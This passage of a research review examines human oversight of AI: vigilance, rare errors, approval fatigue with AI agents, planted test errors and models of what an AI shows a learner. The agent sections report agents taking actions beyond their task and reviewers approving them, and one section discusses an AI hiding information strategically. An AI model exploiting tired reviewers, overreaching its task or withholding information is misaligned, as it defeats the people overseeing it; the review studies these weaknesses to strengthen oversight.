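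Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation also leaves people less able to act when they do notice a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this "irony of automation" to AI. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. The operator no longer practises the job and loses track of what the system has been doing. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

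Bainbridge's argument was about industrial plants, and she did not test it in an experiment. The accountants who forgot routine tasks fit the argument well, but the Polish doctors fit it less well because they had kept practising without AI. People can lose awareness much faster than they lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who struggled to fix even simple faults in code an AI had written, because they had not followed how it was put together.

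### Why a better AI is harder to learn about

As an AI adviser becomes more accurate, people encounter fewer errors from which they could learn its weaknesses. If the adviser is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who checks 200 cases has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of encountering no errors at all.

| AI's error rate | Chance of no errors in 200 cases | Cases needed to meet ten errors, on average |
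|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost zero | 100 |
| 1% | 13% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 10,000 |

A reviewer who has seen 200 correct answers in a row can't tell whether the AI is wrong once in 100 cases or once in 1,000. Learning which kinds of cases it gets wrong takes even longer, because a single error, such as one about the sole of a foot, could be part of a pattern or a coincidence.

These figures hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If she overlooks 30% of them, she notices one per 143 cases, and her chance of noticing no errors in 200 cases rises to about 25%. Overlooking errors also makes the AI seem more accurate than it is, which gives her another reason to check less.

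Some kinds of error can be far rarer than errors in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A more accurate AI can still be worth having, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 12% of errors when the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and 30% when it is wrong in 1 out of 100. The uncaught errors fall from 1.2 per 100 cases to 0.3. But the reviewer catches only 0.7 errors per 100 cases instead of 8.8, so a hospital that relies on her to catch the AI's errors gets less protection from her than before.

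### Inattention or a sensible choice?

Someone who checks less may have made a reasonable decision. Checking is worthwhile when:

error rate × share of errors that checking catches × cost of an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose checking an AI-written email takes two minutes and catches every error, and an uncaught error takes an hour to fix. If 10% of the emails contain an error, each check saves six minutes on average. If 1% do, it saves 36 seconds, which is less time than the check takes, so it makes sense to send the email unread. A missed melanoma does so much more harm that checking may still be worthwhile at far lower error rates.

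Wanting more evidence for a rare event can also be sensible. Suppose a mark on a mammogram is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. By Bayes' rule, the mark means a 95% chance of cancer if half the women have it, but only a 17% chance if 1% do. A radiologist who acts on fewer doubtful marks in the clinic than in the laboratory is partly accounting for this difference. Evans and colleagues call the effect of rarity "probably adaptive" in most situations, but doubt that it is adaptive in cancer screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

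Researchers can't tell from missed errors alone whether someone was inattentive or had made a reasoned choice about how often to check. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency. Even someone who checks a machine exactly as often as they should will miss some failures, so researchers have to compare how often people check with how often they should. To do that, they need data on what people looked at as well as what they missed.

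| Data | Inattention | Reasoned choice to check less |
|---|---|---|
| Checking over a two-hour session | Falls, and recovers after a break | Stays level if the AI's accuracy does |
| Checking when an error would cost more | Changes little | Rises for the costly cases |
| Checking after the AI visibly gets worse | Changes little or late | Rises |
| Errors in cases the person opened and examined | Often missed | Mostly caught |
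| Answers when asked at random moments | Thinking about something else | Can say why they skipped the case |

A tired person finds checking harder and may also reasonably choose to do less of it, so no single row of the table can separate these two explanations. Varying the stakes is probably the most useful test. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. People therefore seem to adjust their effort to the stakes, but not by enough.

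### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, such as running code or sending messages, and many ask the user to approve each action first. People tend to scrutinize these requests less and less, a problem called approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few people paid attention to the permissions that apps requested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of agents.

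Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of field data, covering use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.

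Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one by one and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the data whether they step in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that runs longer without asking also gives people more to interrupt in each turn.

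The experienced users were also unusual. The figures on automatic approval include only people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the figures five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before reaching 750.

The independent evidence in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) is less reassuring. Software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when rushed. The paper warns that if a system learns a user's preferences from past approvals, it could count approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

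A high approval rate is not itself evidence of fatigue. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests, but careful users would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless.

Careful users can also approve harmful actions because the request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as when it named a routine-looking script without showing what the script would do. Some failures would therefore have happened even with a fully alert user. These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people seldom report the times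 when nothing went wrong.

### Planted errors

Airports use a system called Threat Image Projection to test whether screeners are paying attention. It adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and reveals that it was a test once the screener spots it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not.

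Becker and colleagues then tested the idea in four experiments with students who searched for letters. In the last, 81 students looked for a T or an O, both rare. When the researchers planted 50 extra targets among 150 ordinary trials, students found 74% of the real targets, compared with 69% without the planted ones. False alarms stayed below 2%.

The benefit depended on what the researchers had planted. When four fifths of the planted targets were Ts, students became clearly better at finding real Ts, but their improvement on Os could have been due to chance. In an earlier experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. A clinic that planted errors only on raised moles might therefore leave its doctors as likely as before to miss errors on palms and soles.

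Not every study has found a benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, earlier experiments tested seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

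Planted errors can also make people overestimate how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of cases and a clinic adds five planted errors to every 100 real cases. The dermatologist then sees six errors in 105 cases, or 5.7%. If she judges the AI by this figure, she will think it errs nearly six times as often as it does, and she may reject good advice.

This may be hard to avoid, because Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect more targets. Students found more of the most frequently planted letter even when nobody told them which trials were tests. The benefit also appeared when a message pointed out each planted target afterwards, so secrecy doesn't seem necessary. A clinic could reveal each planted error straight after the doctor's answer and report the AI's real error rate separately. Nobody in these experiments told people the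 true rate of targets, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain if people knew it.

Measuring attention takes far fewer planted errors than improving it. Evans and colleagues planted 50 cancers, which raised the rate of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. They thought this change was too small to affect how the radiologists searched, but the 50 cases were enough to estimate that the radiologists were missing about 30% of cancers, give or take 13 percentage points.

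### Rotation, and sending people fewer cases

Rest reduces the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents for similar reasons. But rotation does little about the rarity of errors, since a rested reviewer still sees only one in 100 cases. It can also make Bainbridge's problem worse, because someone who takes over halfway through an agent's task doesn't know what it has already done.

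Sending reviewers fewer but riskier cases addresses both fatigue and the rarity of harmful cases. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a filter selects 50, including eight of the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees only those 50 and stops 90% of the harmful ones prevents about seven. A reviewer who has to approve all 500, and who tires and stops only half of the harmful ones over the day, prevents five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which asking a tiring reviewer about more actions can make the system less safe. That result comes from modelling, not from a study of people.

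In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance that told an agent which kinds of action to allow, refuse or ask about. They saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task than participants using two other designs, but they approved more of them. The rules also blocked fewer such actions overall than asking for approval as the agent worked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

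The approval rate may be higher partly because participants who most disliked an action could refuse it in advance, which left more permissive participants to answer the requests. This difference in who was asked can't explain why the rules gave weaker protection overall. Participants might have done better with stricter rules. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose to be asked about actions involving private data, although refusing all of those actions would have blocked every excessive one without stopping anything the task required.

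Filtering also works only if the filter identifies the risky cases. If the AI were wrong but highly confident about moles on palms and soles, a filter based on its confidence would not send those cases to the dermatologist, and she would miss the errors she most needs to learn about. The clinic would have to add a random sample of the high-confidence cases, in which errors would still be rare.

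## How can human learning be written into a model that an AI uses?

When a clinic chooses which AI outputs a doctor reviews, or an AI chooses which information to show her, that choice also determines what she has a chance to learn. If the AI shows only information she already understands, she will decide well now but won't learn to use anything better. If it shows more informative results that she misreads, she will make extra mistakes at first but may decide better later. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models this tradeoff mathematically, so that an AI could calculate when the later improvement outweighs the early mistakes.

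### What to show someone who misreads the evidence

In their model, an AI chooses which tests a doctor orders, and the doctor uses the results to predict an outcome, such as the severity of an infection. The outcome depends on the tests like this:

outcome = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + …

Each *x* is a test result, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Results of different tests are unrelated. Each *a* is a test's true weight, and *c* is a constant. Each *h* is the weight the doctor believes a test has, and she assumes that any test she doesn't see came out average.

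Noti and colleagues measure how well she does by the average squared difference between her prediction and the outcome. If she is right about *c*, each test adds its own separate amount to this error. A hidden test adds a², and a test she sees adds (a − h)². So:

value of showing a test = a² − (a − h)² = 2ah − h²

If the true weight *a* is positive, this value is positive only when the doctor's weight *h* is between 0 and 2*a*. A doctor who weights a test in the wrong direction, or gives it more than twice the weight it deserves, would predict better without it.

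The paper's example has three tests. The doctor greatly overrates the first, is right about the second and slightly overrates the third.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's belief | Error if hidden | Error if shown | Value of showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

For a single patient, the AI should show tests 2 and 3, which gives the doctor an error of 0.0925. An AI that ignored her beliefs would show all three tests because each is informative. Her error would then be 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 she would get with no tests.

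The best choice for this patient is therefore to hide the most informative test. Designers already make similar choices. Noti and colleagues point out that many weather apps display humidity, which people know how to read, although dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air feels. They also note that people may see the same choice as helpful simplification or as manipulation. A doctor might not mind an AI steering her to a familiar throat culture, but she would have reason to object if it led her to order an invasive test that was less informative.

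### When teaching is worth the mistakes

Hiding test 1 also means that the doctor never finds out she is wrong about it. In the model, she learns about a test only by using it. If her initial belief is h₀, her squared error about the weight after *m* uses is:

(a − h)² = φ(m) × (a − h₀)²

The learning function φ starts at 1 and falls toward 0 with practice. It can have any shape, so the results don't depend on one theory of learning.

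Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the AI shows all three tests, her loss is higher for the first patient and zero after that. If it keeps showing only tests 2 and 3, she corrects her small mistake about test 3, but never seeing test 1 adds 0.09 to her loss for every patient.

| Patients so far | Total error with tests 2 and 3 | Total error with all three tests |
|---|---|---|
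| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 |

Showing all three is better from the third patient on. Whether the AI should show all three depends on how much its designer cares about later patients. The designer sets a patience parameter, δ, between 0 and 1, and the AI multiplies the error for the patient *t* places ahead by δᵗ. The parameter can also stand for the chance that there will be another patient, in which case the doctor can expect to see 1/(1 − δ) patients in all, which is 10 if δ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99.

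The value of showing the same test every time is then:

a² / (1 − δ) − S × (a − h₀)²

where S = φ(0) + δφ(1) + δ²φ(2) + …

*S* measures how long the initial mistake keeps doing harm. It is 1 for someone who learns in a single use and close to 1/(1 − δ) for someone who hardly learns. Applying the formula to test 1 shows how much the decision depends on the doctor's learning speed.

| How much each use reduces her error about the weight | Patience above which test 1 is worth showing | Expected number of patients at that patience |
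|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.64 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.989 | 90 |

Noti and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. An AI selects more informative tests when it is more patient or when the doctor learns faster. With enough patience, it always selects the most informative tests the budget allows, however badly the doctor misreads them at first.

They also prove that the AI never needs a curriculum, because some fixed selection, shown to the doctor from the first patient to the last, is at least as good as any plan that changes over time. Suppose the AI is using selection B and considers switching to selection A. It should switch either at once or never, because if waiting is worthwhile today, it will be at least as worthwhile tomorrow, when the doctor will have had more practice with B and no more with A.

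A fixed selection is also easy to find. The AI calculates each test's value from the formula, then takes the tests with the highest positive values until it reaches the limit.

### When one test hints at another

The results of medical tests are usually correlated. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) keeps most of the earlier model but allows for this correlation, and the argument for a fixed selection no longer holds.

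One example is an AI that always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures to a doctor who is learning to diagnose pneumonia. She never sees an oxygen reading, so she never learns how much weight to give it. She can still roughly guess the oxygen level from the X-ray, but she gives that guess the wrong weight in her diagnosis.

If two tests have correlation ρ, a doctor who sees only the first result, x₁, estimates the second as ρx₁ and so predicts (h₁ + ρh₂)x₁ plus a constant. A wrong belief about test 2 therefore distorts her predictions even if she never sees its result, whereas in the earlier model her belief about a hidden test made no difference.

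Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and both true weights are 1, but the doctor starts out believing both are 0. The AI can show one test per patient, and each use of a test halves her error about its weight. The table gives the part of the error that comes from her wrong beliefs. The rest, 0.75 per patient, comes from seeing only one test and is the same under both plans.

| Patient | Always test 1 | Alternating tests |
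|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Total | 5.07 | 5.04 |

The alternating plan leads to more error on the second patient, because the doctor has to use a test she has never practised with. It is ahead by the seventh patient, and the gap keeps growing because its error goes to zero while the fixed plan's error never falls below 0.25.

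For two equally informative tests like these, Guan and colleagues calculate exactly how strong the correlation has to be before alternating is better. If each use of a test divides the doctor's error about it by α, the threshold is:

ρ* = √[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²)]

The threshold is √(0.01/0.7525), or about 0.12, when patience is 0.99 and the doctor halves her error with each use (α = 2). At that correlation, one test accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the other, so a designer could easily treat them as unrelated. The threshold is higher when there is less time to benefit or when people learn slowly. It rises to 0.36 if patience is 0.9 and α is still 2, and to 0.23 if patience stays at 0.99 but each use removes only about 9% of the error (α = 1.1).

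In this symmetrical case, the best plan alternates between the two tests forever, because once the doctor understands both, they are equally good and switching has no disadvantage. If one test is more informative, the best plan must eventually settle on a single test. Guan and colleagues call this "explore-then-commit" and prove a version of it for any number of tests. The AI first varies what it shows so that the person learns about tests they will later see only indirectly, then keeps to the selection that works best given what the person has learned.

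The same paper proves that a fixed selection can be worse than the best plan by any factor. Its proof uses a test that has no weight of its own but that the doctor misunderstands. Suppose test 1 has a true weight of 1, which she knows, and test 2 has a true weight of 0, which she believes is −1. The correlation is again 0.5, and she will correct her belief after using test 2 once. If the AI always shows test 1, she predicts half of what she should, and the error is 0.25 for every patient. If it shows test 2 once and test 1 from then on, the error is 1.75 for the first patient and zero for the rest. After 100 patients the total errors are 25 and 1.75, and the ratio keeps growing with more patients.

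Random examples are much less extreme. When Guan and colleagues simulated pairs of tests with random weights and beliefs, the best fixed selection had about 8% more error than the best plan at a correlation of 0.5, and nearly twice as much at 0.99. Exploration can take a long time. In one simulated case, a fixed selection was best up to a correlation of 0.5, but the AI had to explore for 49 patients at 0.6 and for more than 150 at 0.99. The patience in that case was 0.99, or about 100 patients in all, so many doctors would never reach the settled phase at the highest correlation. When the AI could show two tests out of three, exploration took no more than about 24 patients on average.

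Finding the best plan is harder too. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In small cases, planning a limited way ahead works well. With two tests, planning 120 patients ahead did at least 99% as well as planning 600 ahead, and it took at most 4% of the computing time.

### How exact does the model of the person have to be?

Most of these results assume that the AI models the doctor's beliefs and learning speed exactly, which no real system would do. An AI could estimate her beliefs by comparing her past predictions with the test results she had seen, but that comparison wouldn't show how fast she would learn to use a test she has never ordered. To estimate that, the AI would need data from other doctors.

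Small errors in the AI's estimate of the doctor's beliefs often don't matter. In these models the doctor makes the prediction, so an error does harm only if it changes which tests the AI selects. In the three-test example, a doctor who isn't learning believes the weight of test 1 is 0.8. The AI should hide the test from her, because showing it increases the error whenever she believes the weight is above 0.6. If the AI estimated her belief at 0.65, it would still hide the test, but at 0.55 it would show the test and add 0.16 to the error.

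Test 3 has a smaller margin, since the AI would wrongly hide it if it put her belief above 0.2 rather than at the true 0.15. But that mistake would add only 0.0075. Noti and colleagues show that this holds generally: when two tests differ greatly in value, it takes a large error to confuse them, and when they differ little, confusing them costs little. If the AI's estimate of a belief is off by ε, the resulting error in a test's value for one patient is at most:

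2ε × |a − h| + ε²

If the AI misjudges how fast the doctor learns, the resulting error in a test's value is the error in *S* multiplied by (a − h₀)², the square of her initial mistake about that test. She is wrong about test 1 by 0.5 and about test 3 by 0.05, so the same misjudgement of her learning speed causes an error 100 times as large for test 1. An AI that can collect only limited data should therefore measure learning speed for the things people most misunderstand.

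Suppose patience is 0.9 and the AI assumes that each use halves the doctor's error, when it really removes only 10%. The AI overestimates the total value of showing test 1 by 0.60 and shows it when it should not. This adds only 0.02 to her total error, because showing and hiding the test lead to nearly the same total for a learner of that speed. If each use removed just 1% of her error, the same assumption would add 1.22, because her total error would be 2.12 with test 1 shown and 0.90 with it hidden. Trying to teach someone who barely learns can greatly increase her total error, but an AI could notice the mistake because her predictions would not be improving.

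Guan and colleagues ran simulations in which they gave the AI one wrong input at a time, let it plan, and then applied the plan to a simulated person with the true values. The table shows the best plan's error divided by the error of the plan the AI used, so a lower ratio means a greater loss in performance.

| Input that was wrong by 50% | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| How fast the person learns | 1.5% |
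| The correlation, when calculating expected error | 9.4% |
| How the person infers the hidden result from the visible one | 19.0% |

Errors about the person's initial beliefs caused losses between the smallest and largest of these. When inputs were wrong by only 10%, the average loss was at most 1.6%. The AI could misjudge learning speed by assuming that each use removed 5% or 13% of the person's error, when the true figure was 9%, and lose almost nothing.

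These simulations used only one pair of tests, with a correlation of 0.8, so they don't show that misjudging learning speed does as little harm in other problems. The formula from Noti and colleagues implies that learning speed matters more for someone with larger misconceptions. The simulated person also always learned in the way the AI assumed, only faster or slower. The paper's simulations with a different shape of learning curve showed similar patterns, but the AI planned with the right curve in those too.

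Other designs need less knowledge about the person. The coach in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a range of possible values for a drone pilot's skill and updates the probability of each, rather than relying on one estimate. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) estimates what a person is ready to learn without an explicit model of how help changes their learning.

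### What if people learn in a different way?

An AI can have the right value for every parameter in its model of a learner and still assume the wrong learning rule. In both models, the doctor's belief about each test moves toward the truth whenever she uses that test, whatever else she believes. But under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Li and Steyvers used to model trust, what a person learns about one cue depends on the other cues present. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* explains that this happens because all the cues share one prediction error.

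This difference could reverse Guan and colleagues' main result. In the first two-test example, a doctor who always sees test 1 learns to give it its true weight of 1 and ignores test 2. She predicts x₁ when the best prediction is 1.5x₁. Her predictions are too small for every patient with a high result and too large for every patient with a low one, but in the model she doesn't react to these errors. A doctor who learned from them would raise the weight on test 1 until it reached 1.5. The errors due to her beliefs would then disappear, so the fixed selection would do no harm in the long run. The same adjustment would fix the problem with the fixed selection in the example with the worthless test.

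She would then hold a false belief about test 1, which would mislead her if she saw both results together. But as long as she only saw test 1, she wouldn't need an exploration phase. An AI designer could tell which kind of learner a doctor is by checking whether the weight she gives to test 1 settles at 1 or at 1.5.

The closest laboratory task is multiple-cue probability learning, which *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* describes. People predict an outcome from several cues, such as tomorrow's weather from a set of cards, and learn after each prediction whether they were right. Related experiments suggest that people don't always learn the same amount each time they use a test. *How people learn about causal influence when there are many possible causes* reports that people were more likely to revise their beliefs about a cue's strength when one cue changed at a time than when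 several did. If doctors learn like this, showing them three unfamiliar tests together could teach them less about each one than the models predict. It might then be better to introduce tests gradually, even when they are unrelated, and a fixed selection would no longer be best.

More feedback doesn't always help. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports that in earlier studies, adding to simple outcome feedback failed to help, or did harm, in some versions of the task. In the paper's three experiments, extra feedback could help if it let people infer which direction a cue pointed in.

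The doctor in Noti and colleagues' model also learns only from real outcomes. If the AI has the wrong weights, it may choose poor tests, but she can't learn its mistakes. This assumption is reasonable for an AI that only selects information, but it would be wrong for one that gives recommendations, because people who worked with a biased adviser repeated its errors when they later worked alone.

### Forgetting and changing reliance

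Neither model allows for forgetting. *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (2018) points out the same gap in earlier research on machine teaching, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a learner sees. Forgetting is not difficult to add in principle. *Optimizing Human Learning* (2017) uses two standard forgetting curves, and in the simpler one the chance of remembering something falls exponentially with the time since the last review.

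Forgetting would probably change little when tests are unrelated and the AI always shows the same ones, because the doctor keeps practising with the tests she needs. It matters more after a period of exploration, when she stops seeing some of the tests she has just learned about. In the example with the worthless test, showing it once adds 1.5 to the error for one patient (1.75 instead of 0.25) and reduces the error by 0.25 for each later patient. If she returns to her old belief after 20 patients, the AI should keep repeating the lesson and never settle on a fixed set of tests. If she remembers the lesson for fewer than six patients, it adds more error than it removes, and the AI should not explore at all.

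People can also lose skill by leaving work to the AI, which neither model allows because the doctor makes every prediction herself. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who delegates a share *p* of their tasks and whose skill, *s*, lies between 0 and 1:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D × p × s]

rate of change of p = K × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − s_AI)²]

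Skill grows with the tasks people do themselves and decays with the tasks they delegate, at a rate set by *D*. Delegation rises at a speed set by *K* whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than the person's.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and *D* is 2. If someone with the same skill delegates exactly a third of their tasks, their skill and the share they delegate both stay the same. If they delegate slightly more, their skill falls below the AI's, so they delegate more and lose more skill, until they delegate everything. Someone who starts just under a third gains skill and delegates less, until they work alone with full skill. If the share they delegate stayed fixed, a small difference in it would make only a small difference to their eventual skill.

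This seriously undermines the reassuring results about errors, which hold partly because practice always brings the doctor's beliefs closer to the truth. When reliance and skill affect each other, a slightly wrong estimate of someone's starting point can lead an AI to predict the opposite outcome. With a more capable AI, more starting points can lead to the bad outcome. Huang and Vishnoi don't fit their equations to human data and say that the model describes the general pattern, so the one-third figure doesn't establish a safe limit for real users.

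Better AI can also mean less practice per case. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), people learn both from seeing the AI's output and from coping when it fails. The most a fully engaged worker can narrow the gap between their skill and the AI's in one period is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the AI's reliability. This product is 0.09 for an AI that works 90% of the time and about 0.01 for one that works 99% of the time. A learning function based only on how often people use something would not capture this ninefold difference. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) includes effort in its model, where more help leads people to try less and so lowers their skill in the long run.

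### Attention and trust

Both feature-selection models also assume that the doctor pays attention to whatever the AI shows her. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a user who stops paying attention to advice that repeats what they already know. Each redundant piece of advice makes them 30% less likely to follow the next, so three in a row reduce the chance from 100% to 34%. The chance rises again when advice corrects a mistake or when they regret ignoring it.

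In a run of 100 decisions simulated by Steyvers and Mayer, which alternated between familiar and unfamiliar situations, users were right 91% of the time when the AI gave advice only in unfamiliar ones, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. In their wider simulations with the same settings, the advantage over constant advice was smaller, 87% against 84%. When users were less reliable in familiar situations, constant advice was the best policy. Steyvers and Mayer have no human data, and they assume that the AI is never wrong. But if people do stop paying attention to information they already know, a doctor whose AI shows her the same tests for every patient could miss its advice when she needs it.

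A different risk is that the person loses trust in the AI, because the benefits of teaching come after the mistakes. In the three-test example, the doctor does worse with the first patient than she would have with no tests, and she may blame the AI. Suppose she then stops ordering any of the tests, which leaves her with an error of 0.14 per patient. Because she learns fast, showing her all three tests is still better over ten patients than showing only tests 2 and 3, unless the chance that she gives up after the first patient is more than about 52%. A slow learner would see many poor predictions before improving and could give up after any of them, so even a small chance of giving up each time might make it better to show only tests 2 and 3.

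### When people read meaning into the selection

Noti and colleagues also mention that the doctor may realise the AI is choosing strategically. If it shows her a blood test but not the X-ray, she may infer something from the omission. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares "sophisticated" people, who draw correct inferences from what an AI chose to show, with "naive" people, who use only the information itself.

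In a version of one of their examples, a case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The AI can show only one feature, and the person has to estimate both. Suppose the AI shows the first feature when the two add up to an odd number, and the second otherwise. A sophisticated person can then always work out the missing feature. If they see that the first is 0, they know the sum is odd, so the second must be 9. A naive person who sees the same 0 guesses 4.5 for the second feature, the average of its two possible values.

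| AI's rule | Average squared error, sophisticated person | Average squared error, naive person |
|---|---|---|
| Show the first if the sum is odd, otherwise the second | 0 | 10.25 |
| Always show the second | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The naive person's error under the first rule can grow without limit as the second feature's larger value increases. An AI that is unsure how its users reason would do better to assume they are naive in this example, because it loses very little if they turn out to be sophisticated. Guo and Spiess recommend this assumption more generally, partly because the best rule for sophisticated people can be too hard to compute. But they also give an example in which a rule designed for naive people is far from the best one for sophisticated people.

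Their work also shows that the case for a fixed selection doesn't always apply, even for someone who has nothing left to learn. In the first two models, the AI has to choose tests before anyone knows the results. An AI that summarises a patient's existing record has already seen the results, so it can pick out whatever is unusual about that patient. Guo and Spiess tested this kind of selection with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. When the AI could highlight up to ten characteristics of a home, choosing them separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same characteristics every time. For a simulated naive reader, choosing them separately also worked better than showing all 43 characteristics.

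## Does adapting the advice to the person work better than a fixed design?

A model of the person is worth building only if it helps people decide or learn better than they would with the best design that treats everyone alike. Improving on ordinary AI advice is not enough, because designers already have several fixed ways to make people think harder about advice without any data about the user.

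### Fixed designs that make people think first

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs on choices about nutrition. Depending on the design, people had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, click to see it, or wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and people who enjoy thinking benefited more than others.

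Another fixed design gives an explanation without an answer. An AI might point out that pilates improves flexibility and leave the person to choose an exercise plan. Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported in 2022 that people learned from explanations alone but not from explanations that came with a recommendation. They didn't test what happens when the AI's advice is wrong.

### Advice at once or after a first answer

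*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving advice later prevents overreliance. People looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs.

In the last of three experiments, 86 people each judged 40 pairs of photographs without the AI and 40 with its verdict shown alongside. For another 40 pairs, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change.

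| Share of all answers | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong, after seeing a wrong verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong in the same way as the AI, so no verdict appeared | not applicable | 1.9% |
| All wrong answers | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Both kinds of advice worked better than no advice, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues report that later advice reduced overreliance from 2.1% to 0.9%. That comparison makes later advice look better than it was, because it leaves out people who made the AI's mistake on their own. Later advice appeared only when the AI disagreed with someone's answer, so it couldn't prompt these people to reconsider. If we include them, the share of answers that matched a wrong verdict rose from 2.1% to 2.8%.

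When advice comes after people's first answer, they also reject some good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. They were better at resisting bad advice, keeping a right answer 84% of the time when the AI contradicted it. With this AI, their caution helped slightly, since they were right on 93.2% of pairs and would have been right on 92.5% if they had always accepted its verdict. If the AI had been right on 99% of pairs and people had responded in the same way, they would have been right on only about 95%.

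Letting people ask for advice did not improve accuracy either. In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so for 27% of the pairs of faces. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it. But when they didn't ask and the AI was right, they made more mistakes than when the verdict was always visible. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for the score on 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict, and then followed the verdict less often, even when it was right.

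The AI was wrong on only three of every 40 pairs, so these experiments can't measure very precisely how people respond to wrong advice. A clinic might still ask its dermatologists to answer first, to keep a record of their unaided judgement.

### Choosing the form of help by reinforcement learning

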